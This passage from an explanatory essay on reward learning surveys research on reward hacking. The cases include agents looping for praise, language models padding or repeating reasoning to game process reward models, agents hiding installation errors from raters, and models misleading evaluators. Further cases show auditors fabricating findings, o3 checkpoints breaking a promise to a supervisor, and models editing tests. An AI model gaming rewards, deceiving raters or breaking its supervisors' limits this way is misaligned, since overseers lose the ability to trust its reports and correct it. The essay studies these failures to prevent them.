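Their Theorem 1 generalizes this. However small the minimum degree of conflation, every policy that maximizes the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With conflation of at least 10%, the proof works for any M above 900 and ε below about 0.033. But weaker conflation may require a more extreme environment to cause this failure. For example, with M at 100 and ε at 0.01, conflation of 1% does no harm.

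The theorem covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition is probably too strict for real reward functions. They expect similar problems wherever an agent cannot often revisit high-reward states but can often visit a state with high value and below-average reward.

Value here means what the best policy would earn from each state. If it instead meant what this agent is expected to earn, it would fall once the agent had settled in the intermediate state. Investors may eventually lower their valuation of a company that never launches its promising product, but a reward model that has stopped learning will keep rewarding the agent for staying in that state.

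### How people's choices produce such a reward

Learning a reward from people's choices between clips can cause conflation by accident, because people also consider what happens afterwards. The usual method assumes that the chance of choosing clip A over clip B depends only on the rewards in them:

P(A over B) = σ(reward in A − reward in B)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference of 0 into a 50% chance and a difference of 1 into a 73% chance.

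Suppose clips A and B each last one step, start in the same state and end in different ones, and people actually judge each clip by its reward so far plus the value of its final state. The shared start cancels, so only the difference in value between the final states affects the choice. If people choose A 73% of the time, the value of A's final state is 1 higher than that of B's. The method records this as a difference of 1 in reward, even if the two states give the same reward. With unlimited data, Theorem 2 extends this result to every pair of states that the comparisons link, directly or through other states.

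In the three-state example, staying in the intermediate state would then appear to earn about 97 per step, compared with 1.9 for the full cycle. With ε at 0.01, the agent would choose the worst policy for any goal reward above about 1.01.

A possible real case comes from a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and others trained Atari agents on learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key that it needs to finish the level, but the trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder. Marklund and colleagues point to a video in which the learned reward is high as the agent climbs. This suggests conflation but does not rule out other errors in the reward model.

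Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. If it earns reward each time a patient resists washing for a minute, and cured patients leave, it may repeat that exercise forever instead of building up to longer ones. Similarly, an agent that earns reward for steps toward shutting itself down may stay on to keep collecting it.

One remedy is to learn reward and value separately. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes fitting one function for the reward within a clip and another for the value of its final state, so that designers can train the agent on the reward alone. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult.

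### Agents that circled for praise

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had earlier found this kind of behavior in agents trained by people who watched them and pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. A model learned to predict these signals, and its predictions became the agent's reward.

In one task, a simulated car had to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The researchers trained new agents on models of 19 trainers' feedback, using different discount factors (γ). Agents that counted only immediate praise (γ = 0) generally did well. When all future praise counted fully (γ = 1), the agents failed to reach the top in the 400 steps allowed, whichever of the 19 models they were trained on. The researchers watched five of these agents, and all five were repeating a loop. The agents collected more predicted praise with γ at 1 than with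 γ at 0.

Knox and Stone blame the trainers' tendency to praise more than they punish. In earlier experiments with this task and Tetris, 45 of 46 trainers had done so. This makes it likely that some loop of actions will earn more praise than punishment each time the agent repeats it, whereas reaching the goal ends the praise.

These trainers had taught agents that maximized only immediate feedback, and they might have given different feedback to agents that also took future feedback into account. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore taught agents to cross a small grid, with each agent using its actual discount factor, γ, during the teaching. Success still fell as γ rose. Of the 42 models of the trainers' feedback, 35 contained at least one loop with positive total reward.

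Using only immediate praise prevents such loops, much like approval with a one-step horizon. But the trainer then has to teach the agent what to do at every step, and cannot just give it a goal and let it find its own route.

### When adding up judgements is harmless

Rewarding each step need not cause loops if the best action earns nothing and every other action loses points. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox compares two ways to reward an agent on a grid. If each step toward the goal earns 1 and other steps earn 0, the agent can collect points forever by going back and forth. If steps toward the goal earn 0 and other steps cost 1, going back and forth only loses points. However, the second scheme still favors the designer's intended route, so it fails if someone moves the goal.

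The optimal advantage of an action is similar. It is Q − V from the proof about changes in an estimate, with V exact, so the best action scores 0 and all worse ones score below 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that people judge clips by how good the decisions in them are, so preference learning recovers advantage.

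This account and the one from Marklund and colleagues predict the same choices when two clips start in the same state and each action has only one possible result. They differ when the clips start in different states. People who add the value of the final state may favor a clip just because it takes place near the goal, while people who judge decisions will favor good moves far from the goal over bad moves near it. Knox and colleagues cite evidence that judging decisions explains people's choices better than counting only the reward in each clip, but that comparison doesn't include the account from Marklund and colleagues.

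Adding up exact advantages does no harm. The highest possible total from any state is 0, and the agent gets it only by taking a best action every time. The agent can't earn a positive total by going around a loop, and the discount factor doesn't change which policies are best. This is the same cancelling sum as before, with an exact estimate.

Learned advantages are less safe to use as rewards. The method compares clips of equal length, so adding 0.1 to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and the error can't be detected from the data. But a loop that should score −0.05 per step would then score +0.05, and the agent might never finish. If all the scores were too low, the agent might end the episode as quickly as possible, even with a bad outcome.

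Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, comparing agents that added up the learned scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action each time. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the task was one the agent should finish.

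Including clips that run past the end of the task, when nothing more happens and the reward is 0, brought the best action's score closer to 0 but did not fully correct it. Knox and colleagues think it is simpler to take the highest-scoring action without adding up the scores. They note that chatbot training already works similarly, scoring each reply separately without adding up the scores over a conversation.

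### Language models that pad their reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a written solution instead of only the finished answer. Some estimate the chance that the solution will reach a correct answer, which is a forecast of value, and others judge whether the step itself is correct. With both kinds, if the scores are mostly positive and training adds them up, the model being trained can increase its total reward by writing more steps.

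In an invented example, a language model starts a problem with a 0.5 chance of solving it. In one answer, the chance rises to 0.6, 0.8 and then 1 as the model finishes correctly in three steps. In another, the chance reaches 0.8 after two steps, but the model then restates its work ten times and stops without answering.

| Reward for the steps | Finishes correctly | Repeats itself and never answers |
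|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| Lowest score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum of the changes | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Sum of the changes, with the last score replaced by the result | +0.5 | −0.5 |

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on mathematics with a process reward model that judged whether each step of an answer was correct. When they added up its scores, training collapsed at the 25th training step. By the 80th, the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5 before training. In one answer they examined, the opening steps only discussed how to approach the problem but got high scores, while wrong steps in the solution got low ones. Training therefore made the model more likely to discuss the problem and less likely to try to solve it.

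Their remedy is to replace the sum with the lowest score from each step onward. This makes sense for scores of correctness, since one wrong step can ruin a solution, and extra steps cannot raise the minimum. Trained this way, the model averaged 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 it reached when trained only on a check of the final answer. But these figures come from the best version saved during each run. In every experiment that relied on the process reward model alone, the model eventually learned to exploit it. In one, this happened at training step 270, and some of the model's answers were just "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or were blank. A single inoffensive step has no low score to bring down the minimum, and the process reward model could not detect that no more steps would follow.

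Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3. But in a separate run that doubled the weight of the process scores, training still collapsed after the model began to write long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct.

Other researchers have found similar padding. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), rewards from two ordinary kinds of process reward model rose quickly while accuracy fell and answers became long and repetitive. A method that tied the step rewards closely to the final outcome avoided this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model rewarded for writing critiques similar to people's. It learned to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its reward for correct final judgements fell.

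Averaging the scores does not solve the problem either. An answer with three correct steps and one wrong one scores 75%, but splitting the correct steps into nine raises the score to 90%. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models learned to split simple operations in this way. With another scoring rule that divided by the number of steps, they instead put the whole solution into one step.

Designers can also penalize repetition directly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) deducts 0.3 from answers that repeat themselves without reaching the correct result. Such a penalty depends on detecting the repetition. When Cheng and colleagues withheld reward from repetitive answers, their model learned forms of repetition that their test missed.

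### Paying for changes instead of levels

The example in the table suggests a more general remedy, which is to reward changes in the estimate. A repeated step then earns reward only if it raises the estimate, and a mistake reduces the total reward by the amount it lowers the estimate. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already found that summed process scores encourage unnecessary steps, and proposed either capping high scores or using the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward. A one-time bonus for each milestone also prevents reward from accumulating endlessly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which course of action looks best.

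Rewarding changes in estimated value gives the model less frequent feedback. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) estimates the chance of a correct answer after each step and uses the change in that estimate as the reward. Most steps don't change the estimate by themselves, so most rewards were zero, which slowed learning. The method therefore gives each step part of the credit for improvements that come a few steps later.

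When rewards are added up, then, an agent should be rewarded for changes in the estimate, while the estimate's level is better suited to a single reward. But rewarding changes is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if the estimate counts as zero once the task ends. Some designers break this condition on purpose so that a model can learn from tasks it cannot yet finish. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) lets unsuccessful attempts keep credit for their progress. *Tev* (2026) does too, but ensures that any attempt that passes the final test scores higher than any that fails. An agent that cannot pass may still gain by making unfinished work look further along than it is.

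The discount factor used to compute the reward must also match the agent's, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes. Suppose the agent discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step, but the designer rewards undiscounted changes in estimated value. Going from an estimate of 0 to 1 and back then gives a discounted return of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent can accumulate reward by going back and forth.

The guarantee may not hold if the estimator is retrained along with the agent. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) says it still holds when the estimate changes over time, while *Length Value Model* (2026) says it no longer applies directly. The way the reward is calculated can explain the difference. If the agent receives 0.7 for reaching a state rated 0.7, the next reward must subtract the same 0.7. If retraining has since lowered the rating to 0.6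 and the designer subtracts that instead, the agent keeps an extra 0.1 of reward.

Training must also count later falls in the estimate against the actions that came before them. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) examines a method that compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the estimate for a two-word answer rises from 0 to 1 after the first word and returns to 0 after the second. The changes, +1 and −1, sum to zero. But if training credits each word only with its own change, it will make the first word more likely, even though the gain vanished one word later.

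## Do language models learn to look good to reward models and human raters?

A chatbot that receives one score for each finished answer can raise its score by making the answer look better than it is, though not by repeating actions in a loop. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model fitted to people's choices between answers. Those choices mostly reflect how useful people expect an answer to be, so the reward model learns to predict that expectation.

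In the simplest version, developers fit the reward model once and don't update it in light of later results. Investors in Stein's model correct for the amount by which managers usually inflate earnings, but a frozen reward model makes no such correction. If confident answers score well, the chatbot can grow more and more confident without the bonus for confidence ever shrinking.

### When the score rises and quality falls

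Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes too hard against a fixed reward model. Precise measurement would have required very many human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's judgements, then optimized language models against the proxy and tracked the gold score.

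They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a program generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. (The earlier example of ten equally good actions works like best-of-*n* with *n* at 10.) With either method, too much optimization could lower the gold score, which they called overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows a simple curve:

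R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's choice of words has moved from the starting model's. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. With invented values of 3 for α and 1 for β, the gold score is 3 when *d* is 1 and peaks at about 7.4 when *d* is also about 7.4. At a *d* of 20, the gold score has fallen back to roughly zero, where it started.

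Both reward models scored the same answers, so the gold model had no information that the proxy lacked. The decline therefore came from selecting answers that the proxy overrated, just as an actor settles on actions that its critic overrates. This result doesn't show what happens when an answer hides something from everyone who judges it.

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimize too. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, and the curve from 2022 fitted the results well, with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence.

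The size of the benefit from extra feedback is less clear. The 2022 study varied the number of judgements but, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, found no explicit law for their effect. A developer therefore can't use the study to calculate how many more judgements would postpone the decline by a given amount.

### A rater who sees only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them perfectly, so the agent can't learn to exploit errors in that fit. But the people making the comparisons see only part of what the agent did.

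In their model, a rater looks at an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the agent by the expected return under that belief. The average of these judgments over everything a policy might do is the policy's apparent value, J_obs. Its true value is J. Standard RLHF assumes that raters saw everything, so it trains the agent to maximize J_obs.

The main example is an agent that installs software. It first installs drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the card. Success is worth another 10, and failure is worth −5. The agent can also add a short instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the outcome is worth a further 1 less to the rater, because people dislike hidden failures.

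The rater reads the log, which always shows a success and shows a failure unless the agent hid it. If the log does not mention CUDA, the agent either never tried or hid a failure. Suppose the rater thinks these are equally likely. The total is 1 if the agent never tried and 1 − 5 − 1 = −5 if it hid a failure, so the rater values such a log at the average, −2.

The table shows the value of each option once the drivers are installed. In the hopeful case, CUDA installs 50% of the time and the rater suspects a hidden failure behind 50% of silent logs. In the doubtful case, those figures are 10% and 90%.

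| Option | Hopeful case, true value | Hopeful case, apparent value | Doubtful case, true value | Doubtful case, apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the hopeful case, the agent should install CUDA and log any errors, but hiding them has an apparent value 1 higher. When the installation fails, which happens half the time, the rater values the silent log at −2, although the true value is −5. Hiding errors has the highest apparent value unless the rater suspects that more than five in six silent logs hide a failure.

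In the doubtful case, the agent should not try to install CUDA. But this rater is so suspicious that skipping the installation looks very bad to it, so the agent gets a better rating by attempting one that will probably fail where the rater can see it. The agent gives up 3.5 of true value to show that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated rater's choices in both cases, and the agents behaved as predicted in the table.

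### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a course of events is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return falls short of its true return. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher than those of a reference policy. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than those of the reference policy.

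Hiding the errors is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5. The doomed installation is overjustification, because it removes an underestimation of 5.4 while reducing real value. A milder example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Theorem 4.5 in the paper shows that these are the only ways for such training to go wrong. It assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. If RLHF then prefers a policy that is not truly the best over one that is, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a simple identity:

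apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

The preferred policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value, so its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation must be lower.

"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater, regardless of what the agent intends or knows. An agent that found the error-hiding instruction by chance would still meet the definition. The incentive also applies to circumstances that are due to luck. In another of the paper's examples, an agent gives up value to hide a bad starting position or reveal a good one, much like the managers in Hirshleifer's review who delay bad news and bring good news forward.

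### If the rater knew the policy

The gap between apparent and true value disappears if the rater knows exactly which policy the agent follows, understands how the world works and reasons perfectly. In the hopeful case, suppose the rater knows that this agent always tries to install CUDA and always hides errors. The rater can then infer that a silent log means a hidden failure, worth −5. The policy's apparent value is then half of 11 plus half of −5, or 3.0, the same as its true value. The same holds for every other policy the rater knows, so the rater ranks them correctly. Such a rater would not need the log. Lang and colleagues call the assumption of such a rater unrealistic, but it makes a useful comparison with the stock market.

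Stein's investors value the managers' usual policy correctly, but they keep assuming that policy when one manager quietly departs from it. A rater is in the same position if they have learned that this agent hides its failures and keep assuming so after the agent changes.

How much harm this does depends on whether the agent can prove that it has changed. In the hopeful case, it can. Once the rater values silent logs at only −5, logging errors looks better than hiding them (3.5 versus 3.0), and the error message shows what happened. Stein's manager has no such evidence to show investors. In the doubtful case, an agent that sensibly skips CUDA produces a silent log, and the rater marks it down from 1 to −5, just as investors mark down the manager's shares after a year of honest accounts.

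A frozen reward model is in a worse position than either of them because it still reflects what raters believed about an earlier version of the agent. Even a rater who realizes this can correct the model's scores only by supplying new judgements.

### Persuading people and model judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied question answering and programming with human evaluators instead of simulated ones. The ordinary training reward measured correctness imperfectly, and training on it led the language model to exploit people's weaknesses and persuade them even when it was wrong.

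For comparison, they trained with a perfect reward. An answer to a question earned reward only if it was correct, and a program only if it passed every test. The model's work became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, this training did not improve the model's explanations, so they were often unconvincing and people tended to say they were unsure.

In the comparison, people accepted wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations and doubted correct answers that were poorly explained. A developer who looked only at approval ratings would have seen little benefit from the training that made the model more accurate. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the evaluators underestimated plain correct answers, so training on approval rewards a model for putting effort into looking right.

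Language model judges have similar weaknesses. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden misbehavior. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or by whether it identified a behavior they had planted. In both cases the auditor learned to cheat, by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established.

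Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The researchers also had to include models with nothing wrong, so that an auditor that always reported a problem would lose reward. With half of the training devoted to this calibration, the auditor scored 99.6 on avoiding false alarms and 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 on quality for a much larger Claude model. The researchers could make these fixes because they had planted the misbehavior themselves and knew which models had none, whereas people who judge a chatbot's advice usually don't have known answers to check it against.

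### Selected for inflating, or aiming at the score

A plant manager might skip overhauls because the company has always promoted managers who skip them, without ever thinking about the share price. Another might skip them to raise the share price. The two behave alike until investors start reading maintenance logs. The second manager will then maintain the machines or forge the logs, while the first may keep skipping overhauls.

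Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. They borrow an equation that George Price developed for natural selection:

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

For each possible answer, *s* measures how strongly it shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which one training step multiplies its probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. The share of answers that agree then rises to 48%, whether or not the reward was related to agreement.

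In one experiment, a small language model answered multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested, and the model earned reward only for being correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Agreeing with the suggestion had often coincided with being right, so training reinforced both. This explanation doesn't require the model to have any idea that it is being scored.

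Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever scores its output) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to follow the developers' intent. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the developers intend.

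Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in code and a company leadership that preferred single ones. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If each copy uses the marks that its documents attributed to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the company's. The documents gave the leadership the opposite preference because a helpful model might otherwise infer that users want what the grader wants. Stating the preferences in the prompt could have revealed that this was a test.

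The method was applied to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favored the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

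Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise, believing the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

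The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it believed that the grader did not. Testing it only under a grader that rewarded honesty would have suggested that training had improved it. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task where the model had an incentive to falsify a report.

The dispute between Turner and Shah left open whether an agent trained on ratings comes to care about ratings, and these experiments partly answer that question. In this training run, the agent seems to have increasingly cared about them. But it is a single run, the tasks were mostly short, and training on invented documents may have had side effects. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this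 kind of training, and the effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, since the method took a lot of adjustment to work at all. Olmo may be different, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs in a way that affected its behavior.

Selecting a model for inflating scores may also lead it to aim for high scores. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. They compared how often each copy of a model used one of two equivalent ways to build a list in Python. The average difference in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Editing tests is unrelated to how one builds a list, so the models had apparently learned something broader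 than how to edit tests.

One hypothesis is that models are more likely to learn this when their training is varied. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every task, whereas a trick that works in one kind of task helps only there. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough, even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework likewise predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. This is a problem for developers because varied training is also the standard way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks.

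Redwood Research also warns in *Fitness-Seekers* against treating reward as the only such motive. A model might instead want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want developers to deploy it regardless of its reward. A test built around graders could miss such a model.

### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can collect new judgements of the chatbot's current answers and refit the reward model during training. This mainly removes selected error, which arises when training settles on an answer because the reward model overrated it by chance. People who judge that answer afresh have no particular reason to make the same mistake, so their judgements lower its score.

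Refreshing the reward model with new judgements helps much less with hidden actions. The new raters see the same logs as the old ones, and those logs don't show the action, so a refreshed reward model, like a refitted critic, can at best correct its average score for such logs. The benefit also depends on what the chatbot has learned. New judgements can train away a particular trick, but a model that has learned to pursue a high score may still look for another.

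### Limiting drift from the starting model

Another common fix is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the chatbot and the model it started from. This keeps the two models close, which reduces selected error by limiting how far training can search for answers that the reward model overrates. In the invented example above, the ideal penalty would stop training near the peak in true quality, where the KL divergence is about 55. But the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes, and a developer who can't measure true quality has to guess where the peak is.

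Limiting KL divergence from the starting model is a weak defense against hidden action, because concealment can require very little change. If the starting model hides errors one time in a hundred, learning to hide them every time adds only about 4.6 nats to the KL divergence. A tight limit can also encourage crude ways of inflating the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that models kept closer to the starting model relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length during training did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

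### Giving raters more to see

Hidden action depends on what raters miss, so a direct remedy is to show them more. In the CUDA example, a rater who could read the agent's commands would see the instruction that suppresses errors, and apparent value would equal true value. Showing raters the consequences of the agent's actions, as in the shopping experiment, works the same way when the agent cannot tamper with those consequences.

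More information helps evaluators only if they can take it in. A real log may run to thousands of lines, and the evaluators who approved wrong answers could see those answers. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. They would also like raters to be able to question the agent about what it did, but nobody yet knows how to make sure that it reports all the information it has. None of these measures corrects a reward model that has learned the raters' judgements badly, so selected error remains.

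### Modelling what raters cannot see

If raters have to work from partial information, developers can account for that when interpreting their ratings. Standard RLHF treats a rating of −2 for a silent log as the value of whatever the agent did. A corrected method would treat it as the average value of the things the rater thought might have happened, and use other comparisons to work out the value of each. This can remove the reward for hidden action without showing raters anything new.

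Lang and colleagues tried the method in four small cases where standard RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. It chose the right one in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the hopeful CUDA case because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The raters' choices reveal only the average value of those two outcomes, so a reward function that assigns an absurdly high value to succeeding with errors suppressed can fit the data perfectly, however many comparisons of this kind the raters make.

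The method also requires developers to know what raters believe. When the raters' choices contain enough information to determine the return, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. But beliefs differ between people, and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues therefore think practical versions should model only raters' expectations about the features they care about, such as whether the software works.
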